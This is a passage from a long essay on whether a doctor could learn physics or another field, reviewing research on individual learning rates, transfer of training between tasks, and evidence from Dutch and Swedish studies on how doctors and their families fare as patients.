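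If both tests have a reliability of 0.9, which most schools would be happy with, and they correlate at 0.8, the reliability of the gain is only (0.9 − 0.8) ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 0.5, so half of the variation in gains is luck. If scores on each test have a standard deviation of 15 points, luck and real differences in learning each give the gains a standard deviation of nearly 7 points. A teacher who gave a prize for the biggest gain would quite often give it to the wrong student.

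Luck also makes real relationships look weaker. If students' true gains correlated at 0.5 with intelligence, the teacher in this example would see a correlation of about 0.35. That would still be noticeable in a reasonably large class, so luck on this scale can't explain a figure of −0.06.

Gains are not always so unreliable. Woodrow's first and last scores both had reliabilities of 0.9 or more. If practice had changed people's ranking so much that the two scores correlated at only 0.5, the gains would have had a respectable reliability of 0.8. But if the correlation is as high as the reliability of the tests, the formula gives a reliability of zero. This happens when everyone's true gain is the same. The whole class may have learned a great deal of physics, but the students don't differ in how much they learned.

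Even reliably measured gains are hard to compare when students start at different levels. It is not clear that a student who goes from 85 to 95 has learned as much as one who goes from 40 to 50, and a student who starts at 98 has hardly any room to improve. If able students tend to start near the top, their small gains could hide how quickly they learn.

Stake tried to get around some of these problems by following children's progress on each task instead of subtracting one score from another. He gave schoolchildren twelve short tasks, such as finding their way through an electric jungle maze, sorting cards by a rule they had to discover and answering questions about a story they had heard. They repeated each one several times. He then fitted a curve to each child's results, which gave him an estimate of the child's total errors and another of how quickly the child improved. (He reckoned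 that the full analysis would have taken 192 years by hand.)

Children's errors on one task typically correlated at only about 0.2 with their errors on another, and their speeds of improvement correlated at nearer 0.1. Errors were more closely related to IQ, typically at about 0.4. Stake looked for common factors behind the results and found four that he could interpret. Two involved memory, one involved numbers and one involved sustained concentration. He concluded that "learning ability does not appear to be a unitary trait."

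Correlations of 0.2 are low but positive, so there could still be a weak general ability. If twelve tasks all correlated at 0.2, a child's average over the twelve would correlate at about 0.39 with her score on a thirteenth, and would account for roughly 15% of the differences between children on that task. Her record of learning other things would therefore be a weak guide to how well she would learn a new one. Stake's tasks also lasted less than an hour each, far less time than it takes to become a physicist, and he warned that learning over a longer period might be different.

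### Learning a job

Employers have records of people who spent weeks or months learning real work. In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter summarised 85 years of research on selecting employees. They reported correlations of 0.56 between tests of general mental ability and success in job training, and 0.51 between the tests and job performance. Both are much higher than any correlation Woodrow found.

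These correlations are also higher than those in the raw data because of statistical corrections. One correction adjusts for employers having results only for the people they hired, who usually differ less from one another than applicants do. In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier researchers had often corrected too much for this, and they lowered the figure for job performance to 0.31. Several other specialists replied that Sackett and his colleagues had corrected too little. The dispute is mainly about job performance, but the training figure depends on a similar correction, so it may also be too high.

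Even a correlation of 0.56 accounts for less than a third of the differences in how well trainees do. Still, it is evidence for some general capacity, since the same kind of test predicts success in training for many different jobs. It is less clear that this capacity is the ability to *learn*, because success in training usually means a grade or rating at the end of the course, which partly reflects what the trainee already knew.

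Most training also relies on manuals and spoken explanations, so people who follow these well will tend to do well whatever the job. That could explain much of the correlation without any deeper capacity. But this hardly matters for the doctor, because a physics degree also consists largely of reading, listening and solving set problems. When people say that she could learn physics, they may mostly mean that she is good at taking courses. That skill would help her less in a garage, where a trainee learns more by handling engines.

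Phillip Ackerman's research from the 1980s suggests why Woodrow's results and the employers' might both be right. He argued that general ability matters most when a task is new and the learner has to work out what to do. As the steps become routine, perceptual speed matters more, and after long practice so do the speed and accuracy of the person's movements. A learner driver has to think about which pedal is which, but a year later her driving depends more on her reactions than on her reasoning. Woodrow's volunteers practised simple tasks until they had almost stopped improving, so by then general ability may have mattered little.

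Ackerman's pattern applies to tasks that stay the same. General ability still matters when a task keeps presenting new problems, and such tasks are presumably more like medicine or physics than crossing out letters is. But Ackerman's pattern also means that the people who learn something fastest at first may not end up best at it, so anyone who says that one person is a better learner than another has to say at which stage of learning.

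More recent laboratory work has linked intelligence to at least one simple kind of learning. In associative learning tasks, people memorise arbitrary pairings, such as which word goes with which. Scott Barry Kaufman and colleagues (2009) gave 169 adolescents these tasks and tests of working memory, processing speed and reasoning. Associative learning helped to predict *g* even after the researchers took working memory and processing speed into account. Since the pairings are arbitrary, no one knows them beforehand, and the final score is a fair measure of what a person has learned. This avoids the problem with gain scores, but only for learning that requires no understanding.

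### Do students learn at the same rate?

Perhaps the search for a general learning ability has gone badly because people don't differ much in how fast they learn. Koedinger, Carvalho and colleagues (2023), in *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate*, set out to identify fast learners and ended up doubting that there were many. They analysed 1.3 million answers by 6,946 students who were using educational software in courses from late elementary school to college. The software divided each subject into small skills, such as doing the multiplication first in 30 − 2 × 8, and recorded every attempt. The researchers then fitted this model:

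log-odds of a correct answer = starting level + learning rate × number of earlier attempts at that skill

The log-odds is the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. It accounts for each extra percentage point being harder to gain as a student approaches 100%. The starting level and the learning rate each have an average value, an adjustment for the student and an adjustment for the skill, so the model can separate students who learn quickly from skills that are easy to learn.

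After the lectures and readings, but before any practice, a typical student got about 65% of answers right. She then needed about seven attempts at each skill to reach 80%, which the researchers counted as mastery. Students differed a lot in where they started and much less in how fast they improved:

| | 25th percentile | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Correct at the start | 55% | 75% |
| Attempts needed, by starting level | 13.1 | 3.7 |
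| Improvement per attempt, in percentage points | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| Attempts needed, by learning rate | 7.9 | 6.9 |

Koedinger and colleagues conclude that a learner who has favourable conditions and practises enough "will master advanced level calculus". The Hechinger Report, an education news site, saw in the study hope that "anyone can learn anything they want" with well-designed exercises and some effort. If so, almost anyone could learn physics, including the doctor.

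The data don't support so broad a conclusion. The students were already enrolled in the courses, and those at college had met the entry requirements, so the sample mostly excluded people who would have found the subject hopeless. The students also had software that corrected mistakes at once and explained the right answer on request. Getting 80% of steps right is also a low standard for a profession, and would be unacceptable in surgery.

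Learning rates also look less similar in relative terms. Needing 7.9 attempts per skill instead of 6.9 means about 14% more practice. At that ratio, a slower learner would need roughly 16 extra months to match ten years of a faster learner's training. Skycak, in *Critique of Paper*, objects that the rates are not as similar as the paper's language suggests, and 2.6 points per attempt is indeed about 50% more than 1.7. Students also varied more in the language courses than in mathematics or science.

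Skycak's other, more serious objection is that the measured learning rate leaves out whatever students learned from the lectures and readings before they began to practise. Suppose two students arrive knowing nothing, and one understands the lecture while the other is lost. The first starts practice at 75% and the second at 55%. If they then improve at the same pace, the model will count them as equally fast learners with different starting knowledge. Koedinger and colleagues suspect that students who start ahead have had more experience of the subject, for instance by discussing fractions with a parent while making pancakes. That is surely part of the explanation, but the model cannot separate its effect from that of learning more in the lecture.

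Other researchers have replicated the main result. Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali, in *Replicating an "Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate"*, found similarly small differences in learning rate among more than 15,000 students studying six mathematics topics. *Personalized AI Practice Replicates Learning Rate Regularity at Scale* (2026) reports the same for 7,161 students. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* analyzed more than 612,000 interactions with an online chemistry course. Students' starting knowledge varied widely, but how fast they learned was almost unrelated to their preparation in mathematics.

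Yet a result can replicate because every study makes the same choices. In *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate*, Lee, Klotz and colleagues (2026) re-examined 26 of the original 27 datasets and found that some students attempted a skill a handful of times and others hundreds of times, partly because many programs move students on once they have mastered a skill. The model fits a straight line to each student's progress, but real progress slows down, so a line through someone's first five attempts will usually be steeper than a line through 300.

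When Lee and colleagues kept only the first ten attempts at each skill, the estimated spread in learning rates rose in 18 of the 20 datasets that allowed the comparison, with a median increase of 118%. The spread in starting knowledge barely changed, so the finding that students start in very different places looks solid. Lee and colleagues leave open how much students' learning rates really differ. But the estimate clearly depends on how much of each student's practice goes into it, and the replication by Simpson and colleagues used the same model on the same kind of data. The finding that students learn at nearly the same rate therefore looks uncertain.

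### What "she could learn physics" might mean

Most of this research looks for a trait that makes people who have more of it learn everything faster. The evidence suggests that such a trait exists but is fairly weak compared with everything else that affects how well a person learns a given subject. As with *g*, these studies could detect only differences between people, so they would have missed a capacity that everyone had equally.

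The argument from experts requires only that people share a capacity to learn. The doctor has to be able to learn physics, but not faster than her neighbours. So Woodrow's results weaken the argument less than they seem to. They don't support it either, because separate abilities to learn different things, if nearly everyone had each of them, would explain the doctor's ability to learn physics as well as a single capacity would.

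In ordinary conversation, though, someone who says "this doctor could learn physics" usually means that she has a better chance of learning it than most people. This might be because she is a good learner in general, already knows something useful, works hard or would have enough time. We can't tell which from her medical degree, since all four would have helped her earn it.

An experiment could begin to separate the effects of earlier knowledge from those of a general capacity to learn. A group of doctors and a group of lawyers would take the same courses in physics, car repair and an invented language, for the same number of hours and with weekly tests. The doctors would probably be ahead in the first week of physics, because the entrance exam for American medical schools includes some physics. If they had no advantage in the invented language, which would be new to everyone, earlier knowledge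 would be the likely explanation for their lead in physics. If the same individuals learned fastest in all three courses, whatever their profession, that would point to a general capacity to learn.

The results might also fall somewhere in between. The LessWrong post *There are only four skills* suggests, from its author's experience of running a small organisation, that smart people can learn almost anything but learn quickly only within four families of skills: design, technical, management and physical. Someone who is good at one task in a family could supposedly become an expert at any other within six months. The author calls this a wild theory, and commenters objected that six months on a farm is typically only long enough for one crop. If the theory is right, people who are quick at physics will be quick at programming but no quicker than anyone else at managing a team, which the experiment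 could check. One commenter proposes a similar test of whether a week of learning a rare instrument such as the theremin predicts how well someone plays the harp after six months.

Motivation is harder to isolate, because a person who has spent a decade becoming a doctor may not care about carburettors. Paying people for their results would help. If the class ranking changed a good deal once people were paid, the earlier differences were partly due to effort. Letting people choose one of their courses would also help, since Thorndike's low-scoring boy could do well only at something that interested him a great deal.

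To find out how much depends on time, the experimenters would have to let the slower students continue after the course ended. If nearly all of them eventually reached the level of the fastest, the doctor could learn physics, but so could most people with years to spare, and the ability would hardly distinguish her. If many of them stopped improving well short of that level, however long they continued, the ability to learn physics would distinguish her from some people, but her medical degree would be only modest evidence that she had it.

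## What professional training carries over to other problems

A doctor who takes up physics has already spent about a decade reading difficult material, weighing evidence and making decisions under pressure. Some of this very likely helps her. For most of the history of European education, teachers assumed such training would help a great deal. Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett, in *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, trace the assumption back to Plato, who thought arithmetic made even dull people quicker. The Romans recommended grammar as well, medieval scholars added logic, and the humanists added Latin and Greek.

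The doctrine behind this curriculum, called *formal discipline*, holds that hard study of any subject strengthens the mind, much as exercise strengthens a muscle. A student who struggles through Latin verbs supposedly develops a better memory and concentration that he can use on anything. If this is right, medicine is excellent preparation for physics, as is any other subject that is difficult enough.

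### Shared elements

By the 1921 symposium, Thorndike had been attacking formal discipline for twenty years. In 1901 he and Robert Woodworth had people practise judging the areas of rectangles, with feedback, until they improved. When the same people then judged the areas of other shapes, little of the improvement carried over, as Bransford and Schwartz recount in *Rethinking Transfer*. Practice at crossing out letters in a text likewise did little to help people cross out parts of speech.

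Thorndike concluded that training in one task helps with another only to the extent that the two share elements. Practice at addition helps with long multiplication because long multiplication includes addition. Latin helps with Italian because many of the words are similar, but it doesn't help with geometry. On this theory, a doctor learning physics could draw on whatever mathematics and physics she studied before medical school, but very little of her training would help her learn to repair cars.

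Thorndike's theory is hard to test without a definition of "element". In 1908 Charles Judd had boys throw darts at a target under water, where the bending of light made the target appear out of place. Boys who had learned about refraction did no better at first than boys who had only practised. But when Judd changed the depth of the water, the boys who knew about refraction adjusted much faster. The old throw no longer worked for either group, so the boys who adjusted faster were carrying over a principle. If principles count as elements, Thorndike's theory allows transfer between tasks that look quite different. The National Academies point out that the early emphasis on identical elements left out the learner, including whether she had worked out the relevant principle.

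### The fortress and the tumour

Knowing a principle is of little use to someone who doesn't notice that it applies. Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, gave people a problem about a patient with an inoperable stomach tumour. A strong ray would destroy the tumour, but also the healthy tissue on the way. A weak ray would harm neither. One good solution is to aim many weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they add up only where they meet. In the first experiment, none of the ten people who worked on the problem without help thought of this solution.

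Other participants first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Roads lead to it from many directions, but the dictator inside has mined them all. Small groups of soldiers can pass safely, but a large force would set off the mines. The general divides his army into small groups, sends each down a different road and has them all attack at the same time.

Applying the fortress story to the tumour problem takes three steps. The reader has to understand the structure of each problem, match the fortress to the tumour and the army to the ray, and then divide the ray as the general divided his army. The match is imperfect, because the mines would destroy the army, whereas the ray itself destroys the tissue. Still, all ten people who read this story and could consult it found the solution once the experimenters told them to use it, although three needed a reminder.

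Gick and Holyoak then made the task more like ordinary life. People memorised three stories, supposedly as a test of memory, with the general's story second. They then tried the tumour problem, some with a hint that one of the stories might help. Of the 12 people given the hint, 11 found the solution, compared with only 3 of the 15 who weren't. Two of those three found only part of it and said they hadn't thought of using the stories. Both groups remembered the general's story equally well. Bauernschmidt repeated the comparison in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and again found that the hint made a significant difference.

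The people without a hint therefore had the knowledge and were presumably just as able to apply it, but most didn't see that it was relevant. Removing the two irrelevant stories seemed to help only somewhat. In a further experiment, 37 people memorised only the general's story; 43% solved the problem before receiving a hint, and 76% had solved it by the end.

A story can also mislead people. In another version, the general digs a tunnel under the mines. Eight of the ten people who read it proposed some way of cutting through to the tumour, although the problem rules out an operation. Only 43% of the other participants did. Similarly, a doctor who treats an engine as a patient may get a useful idea from the comparison, or she may waste time expecting the engine to recover on its own.

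These experiments probably underestimate how much professional training carries over to other problems. The participants spent minutes with a single story, while a medical student meets the same principles hundreds of times. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) studied whether learners who meet several examples form a general rule that they can apply more successfully than any single example. But nearly all of a medical student's examples concern patients, so she may learn a rule that applies to many diseases and never think to use it when her car won't start.

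### Experts just outside their speciality

According to the National Academies' *How People Learn* (2000), experts differ from novices in having extensive knowledge, which affects what they notice and how they organise it, and not simply in having a better memory or higher intelligence. In a classic 1973 study, William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess players a position from a real game for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. A master placed about 16 pieces correctly and a beginner about 4. When Chase and Simon scattered the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared. Later studies found that masters keep an advantage with random positions, but a much smaller one than with real positions. Years of chess had given the master a memory for chess patterns, which wouldn't help her remember a shopping list.

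In the 1970s Arthur Elstein, Lee Shulman and Sarah Sprafka observed doctors working through cases, some with actors playing the patients. They found that a doctor's success with one case was a poor guide to her success with the next, even though diagnosis looks like a more general skill than recognising chess positions. Medical educators call this result *case specificity*. Doctors whom their colleagues considered outstanding diagnosticians were also hard to tell apart from the rest. Nearly all the doctors formed a few hypotheses early and then looked for evidence.

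Later studies typically find a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 between doctors' scores on one case and their scores on another. At 0.2, an examiner who wanted a reliability of 0.8 would need about 16 cases. Some of the variation in a doctor's scores from case to case is luck, as with any short test, but much of it presumably depends on which diseases the doctor knows well. A doctor's overall skill at diagnosis is therefore an average over many particular abilities.

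The low correlations don't show that doctors lack a general method. Like *g*, they reflect only differences between people, so a method that every doctor has learned wouldn't affect them. But the method is of limited use without relevant knowledge. When Remy Rikers and colleagues (2002) gave cardiac cases to cardiologists and neurologists, the neurologists diagnosed them less accurately, even though both groups had been through medical school.

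Expertise can even make it harder to adapt. Robert Sternberg and Peter Frensch (1992) describe experiments in which bridge players played against a computer under altered rules. New names for the suits caused little lasting trouble. A deeper change, under which whoever played the lowest card led the next round, disrupted the experts more than the novices because the experts relied more on strategies built around the old rule. Their larger drop in performance doesn't mean that they became worse players than the novices, and nothing prevented them from learning the new game.

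The philosopher Daniel Kilov calls this pattern the brittleness of expertise. It supports one claim in the argument from experts, that professionals lack most specialised skills, and suggests that they lack more of them than their job titles imply. It doesn't show whether a profession also teaches something broader, because a study of how cardiologists outperform neurologists won't detect anything that both learned.

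### What graduate students learn besides their subject

In 1988, Lehman and his co-authors tested graduate students of law, medicine, psychology and chemistry at the University of Michigan for these broader effects. They thought that psychologists had given up on formal discipline too quickly, after studying how people learn puzzles and tricks in the laboratory. Nobody had looked at people who spend years in a field and keep encountering its rules both inside and outside their courses.

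The test took 40 to 60 minutes and covered four kinds of reasoning:

- **Statistical:** Why does the leading baseball batter usually have an average of about .450 after two weeks, when nobody has ever finished a season that high? (Probably because a short run of games leaves more room for luck.)
- **Methodological:** A mayor defends his police chief by saying that crime has fallen by 12%. What would most weaken his claim? (Crime fell by 18% in the two most similar cities nearby.)
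- **Conditional:** An airport official must check that everyone entering the country has had a cholera vaccination. Each form shows the traveller's status on one side and vaccinations on the other. Which should she turn over? (Those marked "entering", and those whose visible side lists vaccinations without cholera.)
- **Verbal:** Which of several arguments has the same form as a given one?

Many of the problems came from everyday life, and others described scientific studies. Scores on the statistical and methodological questions followed such similar patterns that the researchers combined them.

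Researchers compared first-year students at Michigan with third-year students in the same fields. They also tested first-year students there and retested them two years later, which is better evidence because it compares people with themselves. A separate check with medical students showed that taking the test twice did not by itself raise scores on the reasoning questions.

Lehman and colleagues report the strength of the evidence for each gain as a *t* statistic. Dividing *t* by the square root of the number of students gives the average gain as a fraction of the standard deviation of individual gains, which makes the fields easier to compare:

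| Field | Students retested | Statistical and methodological | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 24 | 1.10 | 0.47 |
| Medicine | 87 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Law | 77 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| Chemistry | 18 | under 0.24 | under 0.24 |

If the gains followed a bell curve, a figure of 1.10 would mean that about 86% of the psychology students improved, and 0.33 would mean that about 63% of the medical students did. The law students' gain in statistical and methodological reasoning was too small to distinguish from chance, and so were both the chemists' results. Verbal reasoning rose in every field, by 4% to 14%, but only the medical students' improvement was statistically significant.

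These results count against the old doctrine of formal discipline, which holds that hard study strengthens the mind in general. If it did, chemists should have improved at least as much as lawyers, since chemistry is a hard subject. Instead, the gains matched what each field teaches. Lawyers spend a lot of time on what people may and must do, which is good practice for the airport problem, and little time on samples and control groups. Lehman and colleagues call their conclusion a version of formal discipline, but it fits Thorndike's theory about as well if the shared elements can be abstract rules.

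Lehman and colleagues think that training works best when it improves rules that people already half know from daily life, such as the rule that a permission comes with conditions. Most people fail the conditional problem when it concerns arbitrary letters and numbers. In earlier research, a brief lesson on obligations helped, but a whole course in formal logic did not.

### Why chemistry differed from medicine

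Lehman and colleagues suggest that this is because medicine deals with uncertainty and early training in chemistry mostly doesn't. Medical students at Michigan read original research papers and learned how often tests give false positives. Their teachers asked whether they would "pay" for a particular test for a particular patient, and reminded them that smokers also tend to drink coffee, so it is easy to blame one habit for the effects of the other. First- and second-year chemistry students took no statistics course. They mostly studied reactions in which a cause reliably produces its effect, and they rarely needed a control group to find out what had happened.

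A repeat of the study at the University of California, Los Angeles, gives this explanation some support. Between the first year and the third, scores on the statistical and methodological questions rose from 40.5% to 64.2% among students in the social branches of psychology, but fell from 47.4% to 36.1% among those in the more biological and experimental branches. Both groups were training as psychologists, so the difference suggests that improvement depends on how often students apply the rules to ordinary human situations. But the biological and experimental groups had only eight or nine students each, and the researchers split the psychologists by branch after seeing that the overall gains were smaller than at Michigan.

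The evidence that chemistry has no effect is weak. Michigan tested only 18 chemistry students, so their average gain would have had to be about 0.5 on the table's scale to be statistically significant. The medical students gained less than that. The Los Angeles chemists rose from 29.0% to 33.8% on the statistical and methodological questions, which could be chance or a small real effect, but fell from 39.3% to 31.3% on the conditional questions. Psychology clearly improved statistical reasoning more than chemistry did. It is less certain that medicine did, because a significant gain in one group and a non-significant gain in another don't establish that the two gains differ.

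The study did not test physicists. Some work mainly with noisy data and others with exact equations, so they could resemble either the medical students or the chemists. The study suggests that two years of medical school make students somewhat better at judging statistical claims outside medicine, such as a mayor's. This transfer is real but modest, and a written test can't show whether doctors use these rules in decisions such as buying a house.

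### Teaching a rule in half an hour

Graduate students choose their own fields, and people who choose psychology may pick up statistics more readily than others. Experiments avoid this problem when the researchers decide who gets the training. Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986), in *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, taught people the law of large numbers, the rule that a large sample is a better guide than a small one. Some read a four-page explanation that used an urn of gumballs. Others worked through examples from a single area of life.

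Everyone then answered 18 questions. In one of them, a man named Keith plays two slot machines for a couple of minutes a day and decides that an old man who has played them for years is wrong about which one pays. Someone answering well would point out that Keith has tried the machines only a handful of times. Three of the questions involved large but biased samples, to identify anyone who had only learned to object to sample size.

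Training increased the number of statistical answers and improved their quality. People who had seen examples from only one area improved just as much in the others. This is much more transfer than Gick and Holyoak found, but the researchers told trained participants that the law of large numbers might help with many of the problems, which is very similar to the hint about the general's story.

Another experiment removed the hint. The researchers telephoned students on an introductory statistics course, supposedly for a survey of opinions about sports. Students called near the end of the course gave better statistical answers to some questions than those called near the beginning. So people sometimes apply a rule without being prompted, at least when they have spent a term on it.

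Geoffrey Fong and Richard Nisbett later tested whether the effect lasts. They taught people the rule with examples from one area and tested them either immediately or two weeks later. At first the training helped equally in that area and in another. After two weeks, performance had held up in the area with the examples but declined in the other, though it was still better there than among people with no training. As people forget a general lesson, they may therefore become less able to apply it outside the area where they learned it. Doctors keep using what they know about uncertainty, which should slow the forgetting, but they use it almost entirely on patients.

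### Skills that scientists share

Perhaps scientific training also teaches a method of investigation that is useful in any science. Schunn and Anderson (1999), in *The Generality/Specificity of Expertise in Scientific Reasoning*, tested this with a real puzzle about memory. People remember material better if they spread their study over time, and researchers disagreed about why. Participants received two theories and a simulated laboratory in which they could vary the number of repetitions, the time between them and four other variables. They designed experiments, predicted the results and tried to work out which theory was right.

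Four of the participants were professors who studied memory, six were professors of social or developmental psychology, and thirty were undergraduates. All ten professors referred to the theories while designing their first experiment. Of the undergraduates with higher mathematics scores, 64% mentioned the theories while designing at least one experiment, compared with 6% of the other undergraduates. Even with the results of their own experiments in front of them, more than a third of the undergraduates defended a conclusion about at least one theory purely by personal opinion, while none of the professors did.

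The memory specialists had some advantages over the other professors. They chose more useful time intervals and knew which factors were likely to interact. All four of them also rejected the theory that the simulated data contradicted. But the two groups of professors were about equally good at general skills, such as interpreting interactions and ignoring small random differences.

This is evidence that scientists have skills that work outside their own speciality. It's weaker evidence that those skills would carry over from medicine to physics, since the study included only ten professors, all psychologists. They may also have become professors partly because they already reasoned in this way. Schunn and Anderson found little difference in general skills between undergraduates with higher and lower mathematics scores, which makes raw ability a less likely explanation, but professors differ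 from undergraduates in many other ways.

An earlier study, which Schunn and Anderson describe, included experts whose training was further from the problem. James Voss and colleagues (1983) asked people to imagine they were in charge of Soviet agriculture and had to raise crop production. Political scientists who knew little about the Soviet Union still began by analysing the problem at length, as the Soviet specialists did. Chemistry professors performed no differently from undergraduates. Both groups spent little time on the analysis, listed many concrete remedies and gave only short arguments for them.

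Schunn and Anderson suggest that the chemists may have had the relevant skills but not the knowledge to use them on this problem. The same could happen to the doctor in the garage. She knows how to test one explanation at a time, but she can't do that until she knows which explanations of a rattling noise are worth testing. Dinsmore et al. call experts in this position "intelligent novices", a phrase they borrow from earlier researchers. They say it is still not well understood how such people use their thinking strategies outside their own field.

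### Solving a problem and being ready to learn it

In almost all these experiments, the participants faced a new problem alone, with no books, no colleagues and no chance to try something and see what happened. Bransford and Schwartz call this *sequestered problem solving*, after the isolation of juries. They accept that it measures something real, but they think it makes transfer look rarer than it is. They propose also testing *preparation for future learning*, which is how well earlier experience equips people to learn something new when they have the means to learn it. An employer who hires a graduate, they point out, expects her to learn the job rather than know it already.

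In one study, fifth-graders and college students drew up plans to save the bald eagle from extinction. Both groups did badly. None of the college students realised, for example, that baby eagles might become attached to the humans who fed them. Judged by the plans, the college students' extra years of education had improved little besides their spelling.

The researchers also asked the students what they would want to find out. Fifth-graders tended to ask how big eagles are and what they eat. College students were more likely to ask what kind of ecosystem supports eagles, whether the threats had changed over time and which specialists a recovery plan would need. The college students hadn't studied eagles, so they were presumably drawing on other biology they had learned. Their questions would lead them to more useful books than the fifth-graders' questions would.

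Asking a good question is only the beginning of learning, and the study didn't measure whether the college students would go on to learn faster. They were also about ten years older, so the difference may not come from their schooling. An experiment with ninth-graders gives better evidence. Some of them tried to invent their own ways of comparing scores from different distributions, while others learned a standard method from the teacher and practised it. All of them later took a test with a new and harder problem. For half of each group, the test also included a worked example from which they could learn how to solve it. Without the example, the two groups did equally well, so an ordinary transfer test would have shown no difference between the lessons. With it, the students who had tried to invent a method did better.

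A person can fail the unaided test and still learn quickly because understanding a solution takes less knowledge than producing one. Suppose a doctor and a lawyer have both forgotten how to work out how long a radioactive sample takes to fall to a tenth of its original activity. Each reads a page on exponential decay. The doctor recognises the curve, since many drugs leave the blood in the same way, and soon finds that the answer is about 3.3 half-lives. The lawyer first has to learn what a half-life is. The doctor's knowledge of drugs saved her time only once she had read the page.

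*Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer* distinguishes transferring knowledge *in*, as she did when she used what she knew about drugs to understand the page on decay, from transferring it *out*, as she did when she applied the page to the problem. Most experiments measure only transfer out. Like the page, Gick and Holyoak's hint is a very small piece of teaching, and many people who had failed without it succeeded once they had it.

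The argument from experts depends only on doctors being able to learn a new field, so it isn't weakened much if they do poorly in one they haven't trained in. The neurologists' mistakes with cardiac cases, for instance, don't show that they couldn't have become cardiologists.

But this defence makes it harder to separate learning from competence. The doctor learned about radioactive decay quickly because of something she already knew, and she would have no such advantage with a carburettor. If most of her readiness to learn comes from such knowledge, then "she could learn it" partly describes what she can already do. Her broad present abilities and her ability to learn are then no longer clearly competing reasons for calling her generally intelligent, because those abilities are a large part of what would let her learn.

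## How doctors and physicists fare outside their fields

If a doctor's present abilities are a large part of what would let her learn physics, it matters whether she acquired them in medical school or already had them when she applied. Records of how professionals live, and of what happens when they change fields, give some idea of which is true. An hour-long reasoning test can't settle the question.

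### Who enters the professions

Doctors do well on intelligence tests. Warne's *What is the average IQ by profession* puts the averages for physicians, professors, engineers and lawyers in the mid-to-high 110s, where the general average is 100 and the standard deviation is 15. Warne is the chief scientist of a company that sells such tests, but the figures come from older research. One source is the Wisconsin Longitudinal Study, which has followed more than 10,000 people who finished high school in the state in 1957. Median IQs by occupation in that study ranged from 92.4 to 118.7.

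The people in the Wisconsin study took their test at school, years before any of them became doctors, so medical training can't have produced the future doctors' high scores. Medical schools choose applicants partly by exam results, and people who do well in exams also tend to do well on intelligence tests.

The evidence on physicists' IQs is much weaker. *IQ in different academic fields* (telescoper.blog, 2013) reproduces a list in which physics ranks first, at 130, and mathematics has 129. These figures were converted from scores on the Graduate Record Examination, an American graduate school admissions test, and the blogger thinks the conversion may be questionable. It would be a mistake to conclude that physicists are cleverer than doctors by comparing the 130 with the doctors' average.

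Averages also hide the overlap in scores between occupations, which Warne calls enormous. Suppose one occupation averages 117 and another 107, and scores within each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 12. A randomly chosen person from the lower-scoring occupation would outscore a randomly chosen person from the other about 28% of the time.

When a doctor runs a household or a charity unusually well, the cause could be her training, the money she earns or abilities she had at 17. Comparing doctors with everyone else can't separate these causes. The ideal experiment would take a large group of people who want to be doctors and send a random half of them to medical school. Dutch medical schools came close to this until 1999 by admitting students through a lottery. Better school grades improved an applicant's odds, but chance decided among people with similar grades, so the winners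 and losers of a given draw were alike on average before the winners began to train.

### Doctors as patients

Medical knowledge applies directly to staying healthy, so health seems a good place to look for any benefit of medical school in daily life. *The effects of medical school on health outcomes* (Leuven, Oosterbeek and de Wolf, 2013) used the Dutch lotteries to test this. Medical school made people drink somewhat less and rate their own health slightly higher. It had no significant effect on smoking or obesity, and people who attended exercised slightly less often. The only large effect was on registering as an organ donor. Those who attended also had about a year and a half more education in total, so these effects may not all come from studying medicine.

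Doctors do not follow medical advice much better than other patients. Michael Frakes, Jonathan Gruber and Anupam Jena (2021) compared doctors in the American military, as patients, with other military personnel. The doctors were only slightly more likely to get care that experts consider worthwhile and to avoid care that experts consider wasteful.

In Sweden the difference went the other way. In *A Taste of Their Own Medicine*, Finkelstein, Persson and colleagues (2022) checked the whole population's prescription records from 2005 to 2016 against 63 official guidelines, such as taking statins after a heart attack. Patients with no doctor in the close family followed the guidelines 54.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% for similar patients who were doctors or had a doctor as a partner, parent or child. The gap was wider for the doctors themselves.

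This doesn't necessarily show incompetence. The gap was largest for antibiotic guidelines, which serve public health more than the individual patient. Among pregnant women, it was larger for drugs they should take only when clearly necessary than for drugs they should not take at all. Finkelstein and colleagues suspect that people with medical knowledge feel free to ignore advice they don't think is in their interest. Some of them may be right and others overconfident, but we can't tell which from the prescription records.

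Another Swedish study found a more favourable result for doctors' relatives. Yiqun Chen, Petra Persson and Maria Polyakova used a small admission lottery in which 188 applicants won places and 555 did not. *Do Doctors Improve the Health Care of Their Parents* (Artmann, Oosterbeek and van der Klaauw, 2019) describes an early draft of the study. Within eight years, the winners' older relatives had markedly fewer heart attacks and cases of heart failure, and were more likely to take prescribed preventive drugs. This is compatible with the guideline study, which Persson and Polyakova also worked on, because a doctor's father might take his blood thinners faithfully and still get an antibiotic he doesn't need.

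Eight years is too short a time to learn much about how long people live, so Chen, Persson and Polyakova also compared the relatives of doctors with the relatives of lawyers. Twenty-five years after the students started their courses, mortality was 2 percentage points lower among the doctors' relatives.

Artmann and her co-authors doubt that lawyers' families are a fair comparison, because families that produce doctors may differ from them in other ways, such as their habits or their interest in health. They had data on the parents of about 22,000 people who entered the Dutch lotteries between 1988 and 1999. When they compared the parents of doctors and lawyers in the Dutch data, doctors' parents also lived longer. But the advantage shrank as the comparison became fairer:

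| Doctors' parents compared with | Difference in deaths among fathers by 2018 (percentage points) | Difference among mothers |
|---|---|---|
| Parents of other college graduates | −2.7 | −1.4 |
| Parents of other lottery entrants | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Estimate from the lottery draw | 0.0 | +0.7 |

The last row needs explaining. Losers could enter again and many eventually became doctors, so winning the first draw raised a person's chance of becoming a doctor by only 36 percentage points. To estimate the effect of having a doctor in the family, the researchers in effect divided the difference between winners' and losers' parents by 0.36. If winners' parents had been 1 percentage point less likely to die, the estimated effect would have been a reduction of about 2.8 points.

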